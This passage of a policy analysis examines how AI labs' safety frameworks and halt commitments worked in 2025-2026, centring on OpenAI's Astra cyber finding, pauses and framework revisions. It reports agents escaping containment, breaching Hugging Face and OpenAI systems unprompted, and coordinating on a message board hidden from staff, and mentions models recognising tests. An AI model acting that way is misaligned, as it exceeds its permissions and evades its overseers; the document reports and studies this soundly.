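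OpenAI summarised the clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. It is narrower than Anthropic's clause at the time, which could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold and did not require Anthropic to stay ahead of that rival.

An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose an attacker tries to get help from two models, a rival's and OpenAI's. Let r be the chance of getting past the rival's safeguards and o the chance of getting past OpenAI's. If the two are independent, the chance of getting help from at least one model is:

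- 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − o)

If the rival is careless, with r at 0.8, and OpenAI is strict, with o at 0.1, the attacker succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until o is 0.5, the attacker's success rate rises to 90 per cent. If the rival were as strict as OpenAI was at first, the same relaxation would raise the rate from 19 to 55 per cent. So OpenAI's safeguards do matter less when a rival has weak ones.

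In the first case, OpenAI would have to decide whether eight percentage points is a "meaningful" increase, and the framework gives no figure. OpenAI would also have given up much of its protection yet still meet the condition that it be more protective than its rival, at 0.5 against 0.8. If every lab adopted such a clause, the others could lower their protection towards the level of the least careful lab.

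OpenAI did not cite the clause in its public statements about Astra in August and September 2026. It tightened its rules for the model while Anthropic, its main rival, was saying no pause was required.

### The July breach

OpenAI had already used the framework to prepare for models it was unsure about. In June 2025 it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. That December, the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. It rated later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same level.

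Then, in July, OpenAI models working as agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately lowered some safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

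Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI staff later said the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that employees did not know about.

OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to underestimating the model's abilities. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. This saves effort when the company judges the risk correctly, but leaves too little protection when it underestimates a model's abilities.

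When the breach happened, no OpenAI model was rated Critical, the level at which the company had promised to halt development. That promise therefore would not have prevented the breach.

### 7 August to 1 September

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. Astra had played no part in the breach.

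OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security rules. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the White House about the delay. This may have been the first time a leading lab committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

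OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work involving Astra. The company said meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also announced it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

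OpenAI put one figure on the cost. It estimated that monitoring required extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the computing it was monitoring. If the total budget is B and the monitored work is W, then:

- W + 0.2W = B, so W = B ÷ 1.2

A fixed budget would therefore pay for about 83 per cent as much of this work as before. That cost is substantial and continuing, but it applies only to the work OpenAI monitors in this way. Experts told Forlini that computing for the breach investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has not published a total.

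On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, OpenAI restarted its largest training run.

On 1 September OpenAI stopped hedging and said it now believed Astra was Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software and worked out how to exploit them. In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental training.

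OpenAI gave no release date that day, saying only that Astra would be available soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to people doing defensive security work. The August delay did not hold up this line of models for long. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and by mid-November the testing company Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

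### What made OpenAI stop?

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in these weeks, and it did not give the same reason for all of them.

| What OpenAI stopped | Its stated reason | When the work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research in which leading models ran code or used tools that could reach the internet | The breach | Task by task, some of it fairly quickly |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, including some training of Astra | To make its research systems more secure after the breach | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
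| Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | Astra might be Critical | As each task met the rules |
| The largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra | To set higher safety and security standards and gather more evidence about the models' behaviour | 28 August |

Only the action in the third row clearly follows from the threshold. The two-week pause attracted most of the attention, but it is weaker evidence that the framework worked. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", and a lab without a framework might also have paused after such a public failure.

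OpenAI's statements do not clearly separate the two causes. The company told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* also reports that OpenAI presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards. Both events probably contributed to the hold on the largest run.

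The breach may also have made it easier for OpenAI to declare that its model had reached the threshold. In the example of the $900 million model, a lab does better to declare when outsiders are likely to discover the truth anyway. By August, journalists, officials and two research firms were examining OpenAI's failures, and anyone with access to Astra after its release could have tested its abilities, so keeping quiet would have been riskier than usual.

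There is still good evidence that the promise mattered. The threshold led OpenAI to restrict Astra in particular, even though that model had not misbehaved. The promise also let the company's leaders stop without admitting a mistake. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety work, Axios reported.

### How complete was the halt?

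OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new rules and let the rest continue, though a reader of the 2025 framework might have expected it to stop developing the model altogether. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the stricter security standard, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new systems before other work.

This may have complied with the framework. On 7 August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The framework called for extra safeguards during the development of a model forecast to reach that level, but did not clearly require a full stop. OpenAI also began to specify stricter controls on the same day. The promised halt lasted only until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, so the company could shorten the halt by writing the standard quickly.

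The 2023 version was stricter in one respect, because in its hypothetical example outside auditors confirmed that the safeguards worked before development took the model to the critical level. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August 2026 and announced four days later that Astra was Critical. The restarted run was for later versions of the model, which OpenAI presumably expected to be even more capable.

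However, a total halt could have delayed useful safety work. The security rules gave staff a reason to fix each system, because they could resume a task as soon as the system met the standard. OpenAI's requirements seem to have been demanding but achievable, the kind Karnofsky thought worked best at Anthropic. So Astra, like Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, does not show what a lab would do if it could not meet its own standard for a year.

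### Acting before it was sure

OpenAI's decision on 7 August is the strongest evidence for its commitment. The company acted before it was certain and went public within a day. It could have asked for more evidence first, as a loan officer who wanted to keep control of a loan would have, because the 2025 framework let the advisory group request further research whenever the tests were unclear.

OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding, whereas Anthropic spent more than nine months on the biology question and still had no compelling answer. OpenAI was probably faster because testers can check whether an attack on a computer works by running it in a closed environment, but nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. A promise to act at a threshold is easier to keep when the evidence is this clear, so Astra may be a poor guide to what labs will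 do in harder cases.

Declaring that a model had reached the highest threshold also put a fairly small burden on OpenAI, so the people judging the tests had less reason to hesitate. The finding triggered a partial stop that OpenAI could end by meeting standards it had written itself. OpenAI made the definite finding only when it was also ready to say that the model was safe to release, so that finding added little to the burden.

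### OpenAI's verdict on its own safeguards

The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that Astra's did. It published some of the results behind that decision. In tests of jailbreaks aimed at cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed to refuse about a fifth as many. Separate systems that screen requests and monitor accounts are meant to catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

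OpenAI also built a test, based on the July breach, that gave a model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but it is unclear what they prove about safety. If a behaviour appears in none of n independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 100 tests, that is 3 per cent, which may be too high for a model that runs millions of tasks. OpenAI also designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and Anthropic has warned that its own models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

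More fundamentally, outsiders don't know what result would have led OpenAI to hold Astra back. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the company left those thresholds out of its September announcement. Readers can see that 91.5 per cent is better than 59, but not whether it needed to be 90 or 99. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made the same objection to the High standard in 2025, calling it "super vague".

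OpenAI stood to gain from the release and was also deciding whether the limit still applied, much like the manager of NASA's booster project. On 7 August it had promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing, but its leaders kept the final decision, and it did not announce its agreements with assessors embedded in the company until November.

No public evidence shows that the verdict was wrong. OpenAI accepted some commercial drawbacks with it, warning customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. If OpenAI had only wanted an excuse to release Astra, it could have chosen looser checks.

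### Was it too late?

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asks whether OpenAI caught the problem "in time, or too late". The company's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and OpenAI was developing a more capable model while relying on the same kind of containment.

This criticism applies more to July than to August. OpenAI acted on Astra's results within days, but it had failed to notice what its earlier agents were doing for months. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close track of agents' records is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI later said that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had the means to prevent it but was not using them where it needed them.

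Others saw the pause as a good sign. According to Axios, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought it could guide how labs handle safety concerns. She argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable standards instead of delaying for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. But he thought how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and the difficulty of verifying a model's behaviour from inside the company.

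Freedman also said that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. If Freedman is right, fear of losing staff may have influenced the decision as much as any written rule.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, days before the Astra finding. OpenAI denied this. Under the 2023 framework, the team ran the tests and sent leaders a monthly report on the results. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputes that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI still declared that a model had reached a threshold about a week later, but the change might make it harder for anyone to assess all the risks together.

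Disagreement inside the company continued after Astra's clearance. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's judgement deserves attention because of his job, but his broad criticism of the culture does not show that a particular finding about Astra was mistaken.

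### A new framework in progress

Eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. The timing is suspicious because the traders at the online broker also changed their limits when prices came close to them. The announcement also came later than OpenAI had intended, since in April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It had 16 months to do so.

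But on 1 September OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing definition and found that the model met it, so the revision did not exempt Astra. OpenAI's stated reason for the revision was that much of the framework dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical. The July breach supports that reason because it exposed a serious risk during testing, below the Critical threshold and before any release.

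OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. Its other documents suggest it wants safeguards to apply earlier and to more models. Since August, it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is below the Critical level.

One of the new procedures resembles the automatic limits in the Konstanz experiment more than anything in the old framework did. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. NASA's engineers had to prove that the cold was dangerous, whereas under this procedure doubt is enough reason to pause. However, people still have to carry out the pause, and the procedure covers a single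 task, not the development of a model.

OpenAI extended this idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards in research, internal use and public release.

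Requiring a safety case would be stricter than the Preparedness Framework if OpenAI enforced it. Someone would have to show that development should continue, whereas under the framework it continues until someone finds that a model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI would gain less by not declaring that a model had crossed one, but it would face pressure to accept a less convincing safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

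OpenAI now covers some of its obligations in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says there that it will continue to develop the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, including where it goes beyond the law. The promise to halt at the Critical level and the clause about less careful rivals are both in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite on its own. It has not said whether it will keep either.

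## What do revisions across the labs show, and what else could explain them?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment when its leaders thought they might soon have to honour it. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework eleven days after finding that a model might be Critical. If labs generally loosen their rules when their models are close to triggering them, other companies' revisions should come at a similar point.

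Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have usually revised their frameworks to cover more dangers or to act earlier. But each company still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and several of the additions seem to respond more to new laws than to anything the companies learned from their models.

### Revisions at seven companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks in place that December. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six did both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development.

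The last column of the table mostly relies on what the companies themselves reported about their models.

| Company and date | What changed | Effect on the commitment | How near its models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Added measures against deceptive models | Stronger | Gemini 2.5 Pro, out by April, was below the levels for deception |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation and reworded other thresholds | Wider, otherwise different | Past an early warning for cyberattacks by November |
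| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Added lower thresholds and stricter security | Mostly stronger | Past the same early warning |
| Meta, April 2026 | Added loss of control | Wider | No sign of that ability in its new model |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Added loss of control and harmful manipulation | Wider | Unclear |
| xAI, August 2025 | Replaced a draft that covered only future models | Stronger | Grok 4 was already available |
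| xAI, December 2025 | Renamed the framework and tied it to California's law | Different | Unclear |
| xAI, June 2026 | Added a condition for continuing development, but set no numerical limits | Mixed | xAI thought frontier models could already help cyberattackers |
| Amazon, by March 2025 | First version | Starting point | Unclear |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment and added risk reports | Weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting | Leaders thought the next thresholds might be under two years away |
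| OpenAI, April 2025 | Simplified its levels and added a clause about rivals | Mixed | One product was "on the cusp" of the High level for biology |

Amazon promised that its developers would "apply appropriate safeguards" once tests showed a model had crossed a critical threshold. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has thresholds for the three dangers METR had listed (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy) and for loss of control and harmful manipulation.

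Meta's earlier framework made one of the plainer promises, which was to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. But the threshold depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, the rule might not cover a model if a competitor's model could do the same harm.

Meta announced its second version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it "significantly updated and more rigorous". The same post announced a safety report on Meta's new model, Muse Spark, and summarised its findings. AllMind's summary of the post says Meta found no evidence that Muse Spark had the autonomous abilities that would create a risk of losing control. So the new category did not restrict the first model Meta tested against it. Because Meta announced the rule and the result together, outsiders can't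 tell whether it settled the rule before it knew the result.

xAI's revisions pull in two directions. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company outlined "quantitative thresholds" that it "may utilize", and METR noted that xAI relied on numerical benchmarks more than most developers. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI still describes benchmarks for each danger but does not say what score would be too high. On the other hand, it says it will continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, a condition METR had not found in the earlier framework. xAI therefore gained a rule about stopping while making it harder for outsiders to tell when the rule applies.

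### Google close to its cyber threshold

Google is the best test of timing because its models came close to a critical level between revisions. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that by November 2025 a Google model had crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the same position in February 2026.

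Two months later, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the security it recommends for models that reach the critical cyber level. It added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, giving background checks and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders as examples. Anthropic was in a similar position in May 2025, but it narrowed its security standard just before having to meet it.

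Google also introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI, welcomed both changes but pointed out that Google did not explain how to tell significant harm from severe harm, or who inside the company could block a release.

The cyber rules did not become stricter in every respect. Google previously tested models against two critical levels for cyberattacks, one for helping attackers and one for attacking autonomously. Its 2026 framework drops the second, which no model had reached. The remaining definition is broad enough that it may also cover autonomous attacks, so the change could be a simplification.

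Google can also change an alert threshold after a model crosses it, if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Whether that is sensible depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose a test score of 80 marks the critical level, scores rise by g points a month, and T months pass between assessments. The alert should sound at:

- 80 − g × T

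If scores rise by 5 points a month and assessments are four months apart, the alert should be set at 60. If a model then scores 62 and Google finds that progress has slowed to 3 points a month, it is correct to raise the alert to 68. If progress has not slowed, raising the alert to 68 leaves too little time, because a model that scores 67 would reach 87 by the next assessment. Outsiders would need Google's estimate of how fast scores are rising to tell whether Google had honestly learned something or just moved the limit, and the framework does not require Google to publish that estimate.

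OpenAI must publicly announce any use of its clause about less careful rivals, while Google can simply count rivals' weak safeguards as a reason why the extra risk of misuse from a release is "likely low". Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards as a consideration for releasing models that could speed up AI research, though it may compare its security with that of similar models.

### A late framework and a missing report

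In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework and said it planned to release an updated version "within three months". The next version is dated 20 August, about three months late. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not limit the models xAI was building at the time.

The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as xAI's new framework and reports safety tests of a model that customers were already using. The delay shows that a leading lab could miss its own published deadline and keep selling models, but not that Grok 4 was dangerous or that xAI had failed to test it.

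Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises to governments. At the Seoul summit, Google had promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations. The promise set no deadline and made an exception for sensitive commercial information, so a company could argue that a late report does not break it.

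Gemini 2.5 Pro does not seem to have crossed a threshold that the missing card would have revealed. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI products, records that Google found the model below the company's critical levels for autonomy and for helping with attacks. But customers could use the model before that finding was public, so nobody outside Google could have objected to the release beforehand.

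### Scoring companies on their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues made the most systematic check of this kind in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight commitments on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence published by the companies by the end of 2024. Two people scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

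The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, and Apple scored lowest with 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with about 40 for the other companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which there were three indicators. Eleven companies met none, three met two and the other two met one each:

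- (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48, or about 17 per cent

A low score may mean only that a company didn't publish evidence of what it did. The researchers gave no credit without public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Companies also have good reason not to describe their security in detail. High scores can mislead too. Several companies met the indicators on labelling AI-made images and sound because they made no models that produced either.

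An earlier review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, had similarly found adherence "patchy" after one year. Both reviews show that signing a promise is weak evidence of keeping it, but neither tested a promise to halt. Publishing a model's limitations is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping its development, so we can infer little from even OpenAI's 83 per cent about what a company would do if it reached a threshold for halting.

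Wang and colleagues blamed much of the problem on vague wording, such as a promise to "advance" privacy. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. The frameworks have the same weakness. Google and xAI both promise to keep risk "acceptable" but don't define the word precisely enough for others to apply it.

### Escalation

Google published four versions of its policy in 23 months and xAI has changed its framework repeatedly, so neither lab seems attached to its original text. Anthropic's long argument over version 3.0 of its policy remains the best evidence of escalating commitment to one.

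Frequent revision of the frameworks does not rule out escalation in model development. To test for that, researchers would need to know how much a lab had spent, what its tests showed and who interpreted them, and the frameworks don't include this information. Meta is the closest to a natural comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta rebuilt its AI technology over nine months before releasing Muse Spark. It then adopted a broader framework. People with less past work to defend may find it easier to accept new rules, but Meta also had a new model to promote, and one case can't separate these two explanations.

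### Competition

Competition explains the clauses about rivals better than escalation does. For models that could automate the work of its own AI researchers, Google recommends security that even well-equipped state attackers would struggle to defeat, but says the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic reached much the same position in February 2026. Google did not need to abandon a pause commitment to take this position, because it already treated this security as a recommendation for the industry.

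Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Over the next four months, Google, Meta and xAI all issued new versions. Google did not list dropping a promise to halt among its changes, Meta described its version as more rigorous, and xAI added its condition on development. The general weakening that Williams and Freund feared had not begun, though four months is a short time.

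Competition can also make labs more cautious. Anthropic's new policy commits it to trying to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public because of safety concerns. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it would limit access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. A lab that fears losing ground would find it easier to hold back a model once its rival had done so. But Google may have acted because of its own test results, and the timing alone is not enough to tell whether those results or OpenAI's decision mattered more.

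### Honest learning

Google's changes fit honest learning fairly well. It tightened security after its models passed a warning level, and it added lower thresholds instead of only raising old ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that cyber thresholds can be difficult to set and evaluate, which would explain why companies keep rewriting them. The Forum represents the companies that write the rules, so it has an interest in presenting revisions this way, but Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests supports the point.

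This explanation is weaker where a company removes the detail that would let others check its decisions. xAI may have dropped numerical limits because benchmarks quickly become outdated, and it says it regularly reviews whether its benchmarks are adequate. But it could have replaced the old limits with better ones. A company that wanted more freedom to release models would have made the same change, so readers cannot tell from the text which motive xAI had.

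There is similar uncertainty about AI-assisted research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. A month later, Anthropic declared that its own threshold for accelerated research had been met, based on what it expected of future models. Google's threshold requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but unlike Anthropic's, it gives no figure. Google would also face a recommendation for much stronger security if it declared the threshold crossed, so it has some reason to want strong evidence first. Its finding may also be correct for its own models.

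### Promises never meant to bind

xAI's first draft is the clearest example of a promise that cost almost nothing. It exempted every model then in development, described thresholds that xAI "could" use, and came with a date that the company missed. The same explanation fits xAI's current framework less well, since the company now makes acceptable risk a condition of both development and release. How much that condition binds depends on whether xAI would ever judge a valuable model's risk unacceptable, and it has published no case in which it did.

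Competition and a lack of serious intent are especially hard to tell apart as explanations. A lab that sincerely feared a careless rival would want to be able to relax its rules, and so would a lab that never planned to follow them. They would behave differently only if rivals became more careful. The sincere lab should then tighten its rules, while the other would look for a new reason not to.

OpenAI's partial halt in August 2026 is the strongest evidence against the view that all these promises are empty. OpenAI accepted delays that it could have avoided by rewriting its framework first. Google's decision to restrict Argon may be another example, but Google has not said what it gave up by doing so or whether its framework required the restriction.

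### The law as a fifth explanation

A change in the law fits some revisions better than any of these explanations does. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says near the top that it complies with California's law on advanced AI. In the 2026 version, xAI lists four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In a footnote, it says it took the term "harmful manipulation" from the European Union's code of practice.

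OpenAI lists the same four dangers in the separate document it wrote to meet its legal obligations. It had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, but the legal document covers a closely related danger. Microsoft's two new thresholds also match items on the European list.

When the table shows several companies adding the same category in similar words, the most likely reason is that they were reading the same code. Such a change is not evidence that a company learned something from its models, and it is little evidence of how willing the company would be to stop one. It does suggest that outside rules can change what labs put in their frameworks without anyone first admitting a mistake.

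### Gaps in the record

The seven companies in the table do not make their decisions independently. They copy one another's frameworks, several belong to the same industry association, and many are subject to the same laws. A pattern that appears at four companies may therefore have a single cause.

There is also no good comparison group. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on METR's list of frameworks, but they work under a different government and in different markets, so even if they stopped fewer models than American labs, frameworks might not explain the difference. Without a published threshold, outsiders also would not know when to look for a halt. Wang and colleagues faced the same comparison problem on a smaller scale, since they could not tell which of the companies' actions would have happened without the White House commitments.

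Outsiders see a change only when a company publishes it, and sometimes only if they are looking. Google issued no press release for its April 2026 version, though it added a description to its announcement of the previous one. Google also says it will aim to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, but it makes no similar promise to tell the public.

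The most useful cases may be missing. A list of revisions leaves out dangerous models that labs quietly abandoned, which makes the labs look less willing to stop than they are. It also leaves out worrying results that staff decided did not count, which makes the labs look more willing than they are. Nobody outside the labs knows which kind of case is more common.

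## Which features of a commitment make stopping more likely?

A lab that promises to halt if a model becomes too dangerous may still let its chief executive decide what counts as too dangerous, demand proof before acting, and keep the right to rewrite the rule at any time. Another lab making the same promise may give up some of that control. Nobody has tested these choices in an experiment at an AI lab, so the case for each depends on research on people in other settings and on a few events since 2025.

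### Who judges the threshold

Whoever decides that a model has reached a threshold should lose as little as possible by saying so. The outside boards that monitor clinical trials nearly meet this standard, but the leading labs do not. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risk from other companies' models.

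Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report if it has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated AI research and if the public version leaves out important evidence. The trust can also request a review. The rule gives Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, because it can then avoid the compulsory review. Reviews on fixed dates would remove that incentive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took this approach and assessed companies instead of single models. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whatever the companies release.

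Outside judges usually know less about a model than its developers do, and they may have no agreed way to assess it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An outside judge might therefore only substitute its own opinion for the company's.

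Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which developers make safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. This would help settle what a lab's tests showed, but someone would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Assessors inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

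Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work in its offices, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also acting as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of these arrangements, using details from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

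| Assessor | Size or length | What the assessor can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Much of what an employee can see | Its findings, which Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Reports that can explain those limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Findings on released models only, after possible redactions |

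Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from the promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

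Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, and this restriction matters particularly for a promise to halt development. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said the model might be Critical. If an assessor on Transluce's terms had found this first and OpenAI had stayed silent, the assessor could not have published the result while the model remained internal. It could have told the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. These terms therefore make it harder for staff to hide a crossed threshold from the board, but do less to stop the company from hiding one from the public.

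With its deeper access to Anthropic, METR could compare the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and it had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the private version that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to that figure.

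A review can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, later updated that review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

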